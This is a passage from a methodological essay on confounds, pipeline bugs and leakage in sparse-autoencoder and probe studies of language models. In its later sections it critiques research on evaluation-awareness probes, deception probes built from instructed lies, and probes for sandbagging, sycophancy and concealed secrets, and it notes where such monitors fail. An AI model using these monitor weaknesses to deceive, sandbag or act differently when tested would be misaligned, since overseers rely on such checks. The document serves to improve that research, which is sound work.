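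The firing rates should come from a large general corpus. In a comparison of Danish and English texts, a good Danish feature might be active on almost half of all tokens, and a filter that used firing rates from those texts would remove the feature the researcher is looking for. Measuring rare features takes even more text. A feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens would fire an average of 0.64 times in 1,000 texts of 64 tokens, and only about ten times in a million tokens.

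A 2% limit also misses first-token features. A feature that fires on the first token of every text and nowhere else is active on 1.6% of tokens if the texts have 64 tokens, and on 0.8% if they have 128. Both rates are within the permitted range, so the filter does not replace checking the position of the maximum.

### Do dense features carry information?

The upper limit assumes that dense features, those active on a large share of tokens, are mostly by-products of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025) dispute this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the dense features' directions from the activations, trained new SAEs on what remained, and found few new dense features. If SAE training itself caused density, new dense features should have formed in other directions, so the result suggests that density reflects something in the model's own activations.

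They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. A plausible reason is that SAE feature activations cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features, one for each sign. Between them, the two would be active on most tokens. A researcher who finds one member of such a pair should subtract the other's activation from that feature's and analyse the difference as a single quantity.

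Sun and Stolfo sorted dense features by function. Some track position, and others relate to parts of speech, the context of a passage, particular letters in the output, or the model's uncertainty about the next token. One class reconstructs the principal component, the direction involved in massive activations. This is compatible with the finding that the features along that direction change from one training run to the next, because the direction can be real even if its division into features is arbitrary.

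A model can depend on a direction that contains no information about a text's content. When Delisle and Tan replaced the value along the dominant direction with its overall average, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60, so position seems to determine everything that matters about this value in Llama. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the average for each position, so the value there must depend on more than position.

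A dense feature with a large d is therefore worth investigating before it is discarded. The first step is to compare the groups again at matching positions, in texts of equal length. If the difference disappears, the feature was tracking position. A feature related to the model's uncertainty could pass this test and still mislead, since it might separate mathematics from web text only because the next token is easier to predict in one of them.

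## Finding bugs in the activation pipeline

A feature with no obvious defect can still separate two groups if the activation pipeline treated them differently. The pipeline tokenizes the texts, pads them to a common length, runs the model, copies a layer's output and often saves it to disk. An error at any of these steps that affects only one group will look like an effect.

People who run online experiments expect such errors and often cite Twyman's law, named after the market researcher Tony Twyman: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." They reason that large errors are more common than real effects of the same size. In an example from the blog post *Twyman's law*, Windows users signed up for a software trial at a rate 400% higher than Mac users. A newly installed automated testing service had caused the gap, though a colleague had suggested that Mac users had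 better taste in design. Ron Kohavi, who worked on experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, recalls in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* that he often challenged extreme results on these grounds, and about nine times out of ten his colleagues found a problem that invalidated the result. He chose results that already looked suspicious, so his rate is not a reliable estimate of how often a large d is wrong.

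Few activation pipeline bugs in interpretability are documented. Most of the documented cases come from manuals and issue trackers, which show that the errors occur but not how often they have produced a published effect size. In one minor published correction, Delisle and Tan disclose that their code counted feature firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which made every firing rate 6.5% too high. Since 106,496 is exactly 26 batches of 4,096, the code probably counted whole batches and divided by the planned total. Checking that no firing rate exceeds 1 could catch this error, because an always-on feature would have a rate of 1.065.

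### Start tokens and chat templates

Tokenizers differ in whether they put a start token (BOS) before a text, even within one family of models. viktoroo's *Is there no BOS token?*, a question on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows that the SmolLM2 tokenizer adds none by default while the Llama 3 tokenizer does. khaimai's *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default* reports the same difference between two sizes of Phi-3. In the most misleading case, described in dzhulgakov's *Tokenizer BOS behavior is inconsistent with Llama 3.1*, an uploaded version of Llama 3.2 added the start token through its chat template but not to plain text. A researcher who used the template for one group and plain text for the other would have given a start token to only one group. A reply in the thread points to a fix.

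The same mismatch can arise in TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading activations. According to the source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the library adds a start token by default when it receives text, but not when it receives a list of token numbers. If a script passes one group as text and the other as saved token numbers, a feature that fires only on the start token will separate the groups perfectly, and its value will often be huge because of the massive activations at that token.

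A start token also changes the vectors after it, so leaving out the first position does not fix this. The TransformerLens documentation gives an example with a sentence about Claire and Mary, in which Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone. GPT-2 scores "Claire" higher than "Mary" as the next word by 6.754 with a start token and by 2.782 without one.

A text can also have too many start tokens, which happens when a template already contains one and the tokenizer adds another. In *BOS token in front of every text chunk*, websterbei found that the code for a Phi-3.5 vision model puts a start token before each chunk of text in a prompt. *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) describes a similar problem with Llama 2, whose tokenizer adds both a start token and a space before text meant to continue a prompt. Switching off the start token doesn't remove the space, which can change how the text is split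 into tokens. In GPT-2, for example, "Claire" is one token with a space before it and two without.

If the code wraps only one group in a chat template, any feature that responds to the template's markers will separate the groups. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen avoided this by averaging only over the tokens of the model's answer. The choice of token positions made a big difference in their Qwen model, where the vectors had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt, including the template, and about 840 over the answer.

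All these errors show up as token counts that are off by a constant, or as a maximum that always falls at the same position in one group. To find the cause, the researcher can decode the token IDs that went into the model back into text and compare one example from each group. The script can also check that every text has the expected number of start tokens and that the fixed tokens around the variable text are identical in both groups.

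### Padding

To process texts in a batch, the code pads the shorter ones with extra tokens until all are the same length. The model computes vectors at the padding positions too, and they enter the average unless the code excludes them. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on padding and zero on real tokens, and the code pads every text to 64 tokens. The feature's average for a text of n tokens is then 10 × (64 − n)/64. If the texts average 40 tokens in one group and 56 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, the feature averages 3.75 and 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Cohen's d is therefore 8, the same as for the text lengths. The value 10 cancels out, so even a feature that responds weakly to padding would have the same d.

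A script that reads activations at the last position can read padding instead of the last token. When padding comes at the end, the last position in the batch is a real token only for the longest text. If one group has texts of equal length and the other does not, the script reads real tokens in the first group and mostly padding in the second. The activations at padding positions still depend on the text before them, so the values may look plausible.

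Padding can change the vectors of real tokens only if it comes before them, because information moves only forward. An attention mask prevents this by marking the padding as positions to ignore. TransformerLens builds the mask automatically if the tokenizer is set to pad on the left. A script that adds left padding itself but leaves the setting on "right" gets no mask, unless it supplies one or uses the library's cache for text generation.

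GPT-2 uses the same token number, 50256, for the start, the end and padding, so a handwritten mask that excludes every token with that number also excludes the start token. The masking function in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils` module treats these tokens as padding only when they form an unbroken run at the start or end of a text.

The test for all padding errors is to run ten texts one at a time, without padding, and compare the results with those from the batch. The two sets of results should agree apart from rounding.

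### Layers, precision and saved activations

Libraries number layers differently. Hugging Face models return a list of vectors whose first entry is the embedding, the vector for each token before any layer has processed it. If entries and layers are both numbered from 0, entry 12 is the output of layer 11. The description of *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* specifies which entry counts as "layer L" for this reason. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual for a library that trains and runs SAEs, warns that hook names also differ between libraries. Reading the wrong layer for both groups mostly makes the SAE less accurate, but reading the wrong layer for only one group can separate the groups completely, because each layer adds to the vectors it receives.

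Activations can differ between setups even when they come from the correct layer. By default, the older TransformerLens model class rewrites the model's weights, which preserves its predictions but changes its internal activations. SAELens warns that this "may break your SAE", since most SAEs were trained on unmodified activations. The newer class in TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the original weights by default, so activations from before and after an upgrade may not be comparable.

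The 16-bit format float16 cannot hold values above 65,504, so they overflow to infinity. Further arithmetic can turn the infinities into NaN, which some scripts replace with zero. If only long texts overflow and one group has longer texts, the zeros will be concentrated in that group and can create a false difference. Overflow can also hide an effect. The square of any value above 256 exceeds the limit, so a variance computed in float16 may be infinite, which makes d zero. Delisle and Tan ran their models in float16 except for Gemma, for which they used bfloat16, presumably to avoid overflow. Bfloat16 has a far larger range but only two to three significant digits.

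The second kind of error is rounding, which matters if the groups run in different formats. Suppose a feature has the value 50.10 in every text at a shared template token. bfloat16 rounds this to 50.0. If one group runs in 32-bit precision and the other in bfloat16, the group means differ by only 0.2%, but d is infinite because the values don't vary within either group. Counting infinite and NaN values, and rerunning 20 texts from each group in 32-bit precision, will reveal both kinds of error.

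Running the groups one after the other also risks a change in the setup between runs. In SAELens, for example, a researcher can attach an SAE to a model so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original vectors, and it stays attached until the researcher removes it. If the researcher attaches one between the two runs, the second group's activations in later layers come from an altered model. Mixing texts from both groups at random in every batch prevents this mismatch and also gives both groups the same precision and similar padding.

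Saved activations can bring back old errors, for example when a researcher corrects the prompts for one group but loads the previous activations for the other. A 2024 listing of SAELens code has one argument for the location of saved activations and separate ones for the start token, the precision and the normalisation, so the location alone does not show which settings produced the file. According to a copy of the changelog kept by Safety CLI, SAELens 3.13.0 began to check automatically for one kind of mismatch, by verifying that an already tokenized dataset used the model's own tokenizer. A typical symptom of a stale file is a result that stays exactly the same after a change of layer or prompt. The remedy is to save the token IDs and all settings with the activations, and to recompute the activations for a few texts before using the file.

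### An SAE from another model

Researchers often apply an SAE trained on a base model to the chat model derived from it, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did with two of the three SAEs they used. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) provides some support for this practice. When Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B-Instruct's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base model, the chat model predicted text almost as well as with an SAE trained on its own activations. The method failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

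Even in Mistral, the borrowed SAE failed on tokens with exceptionally long vectors, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. In the chat model, 53% of these tokens were start tokens and 46% were newlines. If only one group's texts contain line breaks, the SAE could therefore give meaningless values in that group only.

A scaling error has a similar result. The notes to *add experimental embedding SAEs* explain that those SAEs learned from raw embeddings, before the model multiplies them by the square root of the vector's dimension. In Gemma-2-2B, where the vectors have 2,304 numbers, activations copied from the running model would be 48 times too large for these SAEs.

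The best check is to measure the SAE's reconstruction error and the number of active features per token separately for each group, and compare them with the values published for that SAE. If the error is much larger in one group, the feature values for that group are unreliable.

### The A/A comparison and the swap test

These checks each look for a known error, but an A/A comparison can find an unknown one. It comes from online A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users. In an A/A test both groups get the same version, so any difference must come from chance or from a fault in the system. The blog post *A/A testing* (2015) recommends it for seeing how much two such groups vary without choosing a statistical model. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2012) describes results at Microsoft that took weeks or months to explain. A reader's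 comment on Kohavi's page for the paper advises anyone who cannot explain their A/A results not to run A/B tests.

To test the activation pipeline, the researcher randomly splits one group of texts in half, then runs one half through the code that processed the first group and the other half through the code that processed the second. With 100 texts in each half, d for a single feature should fall between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of splits. The largest d among 65,536 features would be about 0.62 by chance, as calculated earlier. A d of 3 means the two code paths differ. The researcher should repeat the comparison with the other group, because some errors, such as overflow on long texts, occur only with certain texts.

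Sending the same texts through both paths is an even more sensitive check, because it removes sampling noise and the values should agree for each text.

The swap test runs each group of texts through the other group's code path. If the texts contribute T to the difference in means and the code paths contribute B, the original difference is T + B. After the swap, the first group's mean minus the second's is T − B. Half the sum of the two results is T, and half their difference is B. For example, if the original difference is 10 and the swapped one is −9, T is 0.5 and B is 9.5, so the code produces nearly all of the effect. If the texts produced most of it, the sign would stay the same after the swap. The calculation uses means because the code can also change the spread, and it assumes that each path shifts both groups equally.

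Both tests must read the same saved files as the original analysis, or they will miss a stale file. Neither test can detect an error that both paths share. For example, suppose both paths include padding in the average. Two halves of one group will have similar lengths, so d will be near zero. In the swap test, the sign will follow the texts because the difference in length moves with them.

### The embedding layer

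Repeating the comparison on the embeddings catches some of these shared errors. In GPT-2, an embedding depends only on the token and its position. In models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, it depends only on the token, because position enters later, in the attention heads. Any separation in the embeddings therefore reflects which tokens the texts contain and, in GPT-2, where those tokens appear. An SAE trained on a later layer does not work on embeddings, so the researcher fits a simple probe to them and scores it on held-out texts.

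The embedding-layer check is most precise for last-token activations. If every text ends with the same template token, that token's embedding in Llama is identical in both groups, so the AUROC must be exactly 0.5. Any other value means that some activations were read at a different token, such as padding. In GPT-2, the embedding also depends on the token's position, and therefore on the length of the text, so groups of different lengths would separate even without a bug.

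Separation is harder to interpret in averages over all tokens, because a start token added to only one group would cause it, but so would an ordinary difference in vocabulary, such as that between Danish and English. If the embeddings separate the groups as well as layer 20 does, the feature may be detecting only particular words. If the embeddings don't separate the groups at all, individual tokens probably don't explain the effect, but the code may still have read different layers for the two groups.

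## Prompt sets that differ in more than the concept

If the same correct code processed both groups, a large effect has to come from the texts. But two sets of texts that differ in one concept usually differ in other ways too, because researchers take them from different sources or generate them under different instructions. Dishonest answers may be shorter than honest ones, for example, and harmful requests may contain more commands. Such a difference, called a confound, can separate the groups just as well as the concept can, and the effect size alone does not show which is responsible.

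Surface properties strongly influence SAE features. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) varied the script, wording, language and meaning of texts separately in experiments on Gemma 3 models. Script had the largest effect, followed by wording and language, then meaning. The order was the same for an SAE with 16 times as many features. When two sets of texts differ in both wording and meaning, wording may therefore produce much of the difference in SAE features.

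### Length

Take again a feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens. It fires at least once in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 40%, of texts with 50 tokens and in 99% of texts with 500 tokens. If a researcher records only whether the feature fired, the formula for on-off features gives

d = (0.993 − 0.395) / sqrt( (0.993 × 0.007 + 0.395 × 0.605) / 2 ) ≈ 1.7.

The AUROC is 0.80, which is a very large effect by the usual benchmarks, but the feature is unrelated to the texts' subject matter.

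For these two lengths, however, no firing rate gives a d above about 2.0 if we record only whether the feature fired. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens is absent from most texts of either length, and one that fires on 5% is present in nearly all of them. A d of 10 requires a different measure, such as the sum of the activations. A feature that fires on 12% of tokens fires on average 6 times in the short texts and 60 times in the long ones, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 7.3, which gives a d of 10 for the number of firings.

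Cutting all texts to the same length removes length as a confound, but a prompt that loses its last sentence may no longer contain a question or request. Histogram matching keeps the texts whole. The researcher divides the range of lengths into bins and draws the same number of texts from each group in every bin.

It also helps to know which features depend on length. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the longest 10% of human-written texts with the shortest 10% within each domain, and kept the features that were among the ten with the largest difference in every domain. This excludes features that differ only because, for example, long news articles cover different subjects from short ones. The same comparison can be made within one group of an experiment. If a supposed dishonesty feature also separates long honest texts from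 short honest texts, length probably explains part of its effect.

### Format and the 2×2 design

Language models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. To find out whether models internally represent being tested, researchers have trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions also have a rigid layout, often with lettered answer options, that most user messages lack.

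Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with a 2×2 design, using four sets of prompts to cover every combination. Two were the usual sets of benchmark questions (from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and first messages of chatbot conversations (from ShareGPT). For the third set, Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, leaving out those that fitted neither form. The fourth set stood in for casual evaluation prompts and consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues.

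The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages only 113. Devbunova therefore matched these two sets by length, using 30 bins, which left 1,076 prompts in each. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard probe learned only from the two usual sets, and a paired probe learned from all four. At layer 24, they classed the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

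| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe separated its own two groups almost perfectly, but it also classed 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation. The figure was nearly the same at layers 8, 16, 30 and 31. The probe responded to the layout rather than the tone, since it classed almost none of the messages as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in formal academic language without the benchmark layout.

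Confounds can reduce an effect as well as create one, and a second confound at first hid part of this result. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an answer in some rewrites, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classed only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

The paired probe's error rate of 7.2% is weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation itself. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can usually separate four recognisable sources into two classes, however they are grouped. The MuTual lines are also poor examples of evaluation, which Devbunova partly concedes by calling them an approximation. An opening line of dialogue contains little to suggest a test, yet the paired probe classed every one as evaluation. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, so a probe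 that recognised short lines of dialogue would have done equally well. A stronger test would take its casual evaluation prompts from a source absent from training.

The same design works for a single SAE feature. Let BE, CE, BD and CD be its mean values on benchmark-format evaluation, casual evaluation, benchmark-format deployment and casual deployment prompts. Then

context effect = ( (BE − BD) + (CE − CD) ) / 2,

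format effect = ( (BE − CE) + (BD − CD) ) / 2.

The two effects add up to BE − CD, the only difference the usual comparison measures. A difference of 10 could therefore come entirely from context, entirely from format, or from a mixture of the two.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran Devbunova's prompts through Gemma-3-1B-Instruct and measured its SAE features. Feature 547 had the largest difference in favour of evaluation, with a mean of 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. In the casual format, its mean was 44.6 on the MuTual lines (evaluation) and 13.8 on the length-matched ShareGPT messages (deployment). In the benchmark format, it was only 1.6 on the benchmark questions (evaluation) and 2.7 on the rewritten messages (deployment). The context effect averages 15 across the two formats, but it comes entirely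 from the casual prompts, since the difference among benchmark-format prompts is −1.1. A context effect is convincing only if it appears in both formats, so this feature does not detect evaluation. Nayan and colleagues conclude from individual tokens that it responds to question-and-answer scaffolding, but that is hard to reconcile with its low values on both benchmark-format sets.

They also asked the models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. The best AUROC among the models was 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts and 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. Probes trained on a different set of prompts did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 for ten Gemma models. But these are the values at each model's best layer. The averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60, so choosing the layer after seeing the scores probably accounts for part of the result.

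Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the internal signal does not depend on format. In another experiment, a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they rewrote prompts in ways that sharply reduced the model's own accuracy. But these rewrites added the same text to the beginning or end of every prompt, so any difference in format between the groups remained. A rewrite can expose a format confound only if it breaks the link between format and label, as Devbunova's did.

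### Instructions and deception probes

To obtain dishonest answers, researchers usually tell a model to lie. The instruction to lie then precedes every text in one group and none in the other. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used this method with four Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for an honest answer and once with one asking for a deliberately false answer. Probes on the last token of the answer had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000.

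Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. By the formula 1 − e/2, where e is the share of mislabeled answers, even a perfect detector of false answers could score only 0.80 to 0.86. Kumar's check for correct answers is crude because it matches only the exact wording of the expected answer. It counted a reply that set the musical *South Pacific* in World War II as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But an AUROC of 0.998 would require e to be at most 0.4%, and no plausible flaw in the check could explain a difference that large.

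Kumar also scored successful and failed lies separately against honest answers. The AUROCs were 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones in the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model. The probe must therefore respond to something that both kinds of lie share, and the instruction is the obvious candidate.

These scores do not establish Kumar's conclusion that the probe cannot tell successful lies from failed ones. If honest answers had probe values around 0, failed lies around 5 and successful lies around 10, both AUROCs would be 1.000 even though the probe also separated the two kinds of lie. Comparing successful lies directly with failed ones would test the conclusion, and since all the lies were given under the same system prompt, it would also remove the instruction as a confound. The comparison would have to use questions from the same source, because the 4B model avoided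 the correct answer on 80% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset but on only 34% of those from MMLU.

The AUROC also exceeded 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers in all four models, where a model has done little of its processing, which points to the instruction. Kumar also suspected the system prompt and excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. This does not remove the confound, because later layers can carry forward what earlier layers added.

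In the second result, a classifier that used only the words of the answers had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. Kumar reads the large gap between this classifier and the probe as a sign that models, especially larger ones, encode deception in ways that differ from the surface text. A simpler explanation is that the last token's vector can contain information from the system prompt, which is not part of the answer.

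Kumar also offers a more favourable interpretation, that the probe detects an intent to deceive. The model might form this intent when it reads the instruction, whether or not its answer turns out to be false, and a monitor for it would be useful. Kumar considers it more likely that the probe only detects that the model has recognised the instruction, but does not rule out intent. Recognition and intent always occur together in these data, so separating them would require examples of uninstructed deception.

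Kumar added a style instruction to both system prompts, such as to answer like a pirate or with heavy sarcasm. Training on more varied texts raised the average AUROC by about 0.06. For the 27B model, a probe trained on plain answers averaged 0.921 on four styles, and a probe trained on plain answers and four other styles averaged 0.983 at the same layer. For the 4B model, the average rose from 0.916 to 0.979. The gain for the 27B model would look much larger if 0.983 were compared with the result of the first experiment, in which a probe trained on plain answers averaged 0.485 over all eight styles, but that experiment used a different layer. All the styled prompts also kept the original instruction to be honest or to lie, so a probe that had become better at recognising the instruction would show the same improvement.

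### Textual evidence and text-only baselines

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the label away, such as a system prompt or reasoning that mentions the behaviour. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also tested models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. Compared with the unfiltered evaluation, AUROC on these models fell from 0.74 to 0.58 for bias and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. This comparison changes the model as well as the text, so some of the drop could come from the extra training.

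Leaving the revealing tokens out of an average is not enough to remove their information, because later tokens' vectors can still contain it. Deleting the text and running the model again prevents this. If the deleted text is the instruction that produced the behaviour, the researcher should keep the original answer rather than let the model write a new one.

A text-only baseline, such as the word-count classifier mentioned earlier, shows how well wording alone could separate the groups. The most common kind, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words and phrases that occur in few texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the TF-IDF baseline had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Slurs and stock phrases make such texts easy to identify. For sentiment, the baseline reached only 0.83 and an activation-based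 method reached 0.97, probably because word counts miss negations such as "not bad".

Other comparisons of probes with simple text classifiers are also mixed. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier using only counts of word sequences detected malicious requests about as well as probes did, and traced the probes' success to trigger words and patterns of instruction. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), however, a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

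When a text baseline matches the probe, the probe may still be detecting the concept, but these texts cannot be used to distinguish that from detecting words. A baseline that does worse than the probe rules out only the cues it can measure. In Kumar's experiment, the text baseline was at chance, although the system prompt still separated the groups completely. It is therefore worth computing the AUROC of a few other simple quantities, such as the number of tokens or line breaks and the presence of a system prompt.

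The baseline also needs as many labeled texts as the probe, because a baseline trained on too few makes the activations look more informative than they are. For toxic text, the AUROC in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* was 0.836 with 500 labeled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000.

### Transfer to other datasets

If the training and test texts come from the same source, they share its confounds, so testing on held-out texts cannot reveal them. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues make this argument about machine learning for computer networks. They examined nine published models for tasks such as detecting malicious traffic, all with near-perfect scores on test data that resembled their training data. They judged none of the models credible and traced every failure to how the data was collected, generated, represented or used. Their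 article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and they chose the models through an informal survey of papers that looked successful, so their result does not show how often such models fail in general.

In a dataset from another source, the confound may no longer be correlated with the label. Kumar tested each deception probe on two other datasets, a role-play dataset and MASK, which contains answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. The probes trained on factual questions had AUROCs between 0.147 and 0.753 on MASK, depending on the model. Those trained on MASK had AUROCs between 0.327 and 0.533 on the factual questions.

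An AUROC of 0.147 means that the probe scored the honest answer above the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs, so it had learned to detect something that was more common among the honest answers in MASK. Kumar infers that different kinds of deception occupy different directions in the model, but a confound that was reversed in the second dataset would give the same result. Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset and saw no improvement. However, the 27B model's average before any change of layer is 0.60 in that check and 0.42 in the main results.

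A feature can also transfer poorly because the model represents the concept differently in different domains. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the best single features were about 80% accurate and a probe on the full activations about 90%. Both did well on equations with known or unknown variables at layer 31 but were much less consistent on other datasets, and the probe did badly on questions about real and invented celebrities. Yet a direct search on the other datasets found features that worked well there. The model may represent answerability in several domain-specific ways, in which case a feature could be accurate in one domain without detecting the general concept.

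The choice of training data mattered just as much. When Heindrich and colleagues searched for features using BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, transfer was considerably worse. Its unanswerable examples pair questions with passages from similar examples, so a feature could score well by detecting mismatched passages, without detecting other kinds of unanswerable question.

Good transfer to a second dataset is convincing only if that dataset lacks the suspected confound. Earlier probes for evaluation awareness transferred to new benchmarks, but Devbunova points out that existing datasets rarely break the correlation between evaluation and benchmark format.

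### Leakage between training and test texts

The analysis can also draw on information about the label from a source that would be absent in real use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of such leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. It describes eight types, several of which apply directly to probes.

The most damaging error is probably the double dipping described earlier, in which a researcher chooses features on all the data before splitting it. Suppose there are 20 texts per group and 65,536 independent features, none of them related to the groups. By chance, the 100 features with the highest d will average about 1.0. If the researcher standardises these features and adds them up, the difference between the group means grows to about 100, but the standard deviation grows only to √100, or 10. The sum therefore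 has a d of about 10, even though the features are pure noise. Cross-validation after the selection would not expose the error, because the held-out texts had already helped to choose the features. On new texts, d would be close to zero.

Other preprocessing is usually less harmful. Standardising with the mean and standard deviation of all the texts tends to change little because it uses no labels. Oversampling, which copies texts from the smaller group until the groups are equal in size, is riskier. If it is done before the split, copies of the same text can end up in both the training and test sets.

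Duplicates in the original data have the same effect. Suppose a probe is right on 70% of new texts and on every text it saw in training. If 20% of the test texts also occur in the training set, its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Duplicates on this scale exaggerate a result but do not make a weak probe look near-perfect. Delisle and Tan guarded against both problems when they trained classifiers on SAE features in their study of massive activations. They removed duplicates, including test texts that also appeared in the training data, and repeated the feature selection and standardisation within each training fold.

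Removing exact duplicates does not make the remaining examples independent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used probes to identify the secret word that a fine-tuned model was concealing. The probes succeeded even when the model's visible text was unrelated to the word. But activations from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) could appear in both the training and test sets. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have partly detected the checkpoint rather than the word. Keeping each checkpoint's activations in only one of the two sets would test this, provided that several checkpoints conceal the same word.

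Kapoor and Narayanan also count unrepresentative test data as leakage. One of their examples is a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they keep only clear examples of a concept. Suppose the degree of dishonesty in texts is normally distributed, and a feature's value is that degree plus normally distributed noise of equal variance. Splitting all the texts at the median degree of dishonesty gives a d of 1.4, while comparing only the most and least dishonest tenths gives a d of 3.2 for the same feature.

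Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed papers on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed that complex models outperformed logistic regression contained leakage, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage. None of the errors was visible from the papers alone. A published d or AUROC is therefore much easier to assess if the researchers also release the code that splits the data and the list of texts on each side.

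## Null controls and what each can rule out

Rewriting prompts or testing on another dataset exposes a confound only if the researcher has guessed what it might be. Null controls do not require such a specific guess. The researcher replaces one part of the analysis with a random version, so that the claimed effect cannot exist, and leaves the rest as it was. If the result hardly changes, it did not depend on the replaced part. The A/A comparison and the synthetic copies in the knockoff method work this way. The controls below randomise other parts, starting with those that take the least work.

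| Control | What the researcher randomises | What it can rule out | What it misses | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which text belongs to which group | Chance, including chance from searching many features | Every real difference between the groups, so every confound | Repeating the statistics |
| Control task | The label of each word, template or source | A probe that has memorised words or templates | Confounds that the model represents clearly | Training more probes |
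| Random directions | The direction along which activations are read | A difference so large that many directions show it | Confounds with a small share of the activations | Projecting the same activations again |
| SAE with random parts | The encoder or decoder weights | Results that do not depend on what the SAE learned | Confounds in the texts | Training new SAEs |
| Random network | The language model's weights | Results that need only the tokens | Confounds that only a trained model represents | New activations and a new probe or SAE |

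### Shuffled labels

The researcher reassigns the labels to the texts at random, keeps the group sizes, and reruns the whole analysis, including any search for the best feature. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where k is the number of shuffles with a result at least as large as the real one. Méloux and colleagues use the same formula for several kinds of null control. The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible assignments, so p is never zero. If each cluster of texts belongs to a single group, the researcher has to shuffle the labels of whole clusters.

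Every shuffle repeats the search, so this control corrects for picking the best of thousands of features, however the features are correlated. In the shuffle test mentioned earlier, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the raw difference in means because a standardised score came out larger under shuffled labels than under real ones. They attribute this to reconstruction noise in the standard deviation. But the raw difference is biased towards features with large values. The feature with the largest raw difference, 31.55, ranked 15th by their standardised score, and the feature that ranked first by that score had a raw difference of 11.87.

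Shuffled labels cannot expose a confound. Suppose every dishonest text has about 80 tokens, every honest text has about 40, and a feature that measures only length has a d of 10. After a shuffle, each group contains about as many long texts as short ones, so d is close to zero and the feature passes with the lowest possible p-value. Shuffling breaks the label's link to both dishonesty and length, so the test gives the same result whichever of the two the feature responds to.

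A restricted shuffle can help when the researcher suspects a particular confound. If the researcher swaps labels only among texts of similar length, the long texts stay mostly dishonest in every shuffle, and a length feature keeps much of its d. In the example above, length and label coincide completely, so every shuffle reproduces the real labels and p is 1. This result is correct, because the researcher cannot use these texts to distinguish the two explanations.

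### Control tasks

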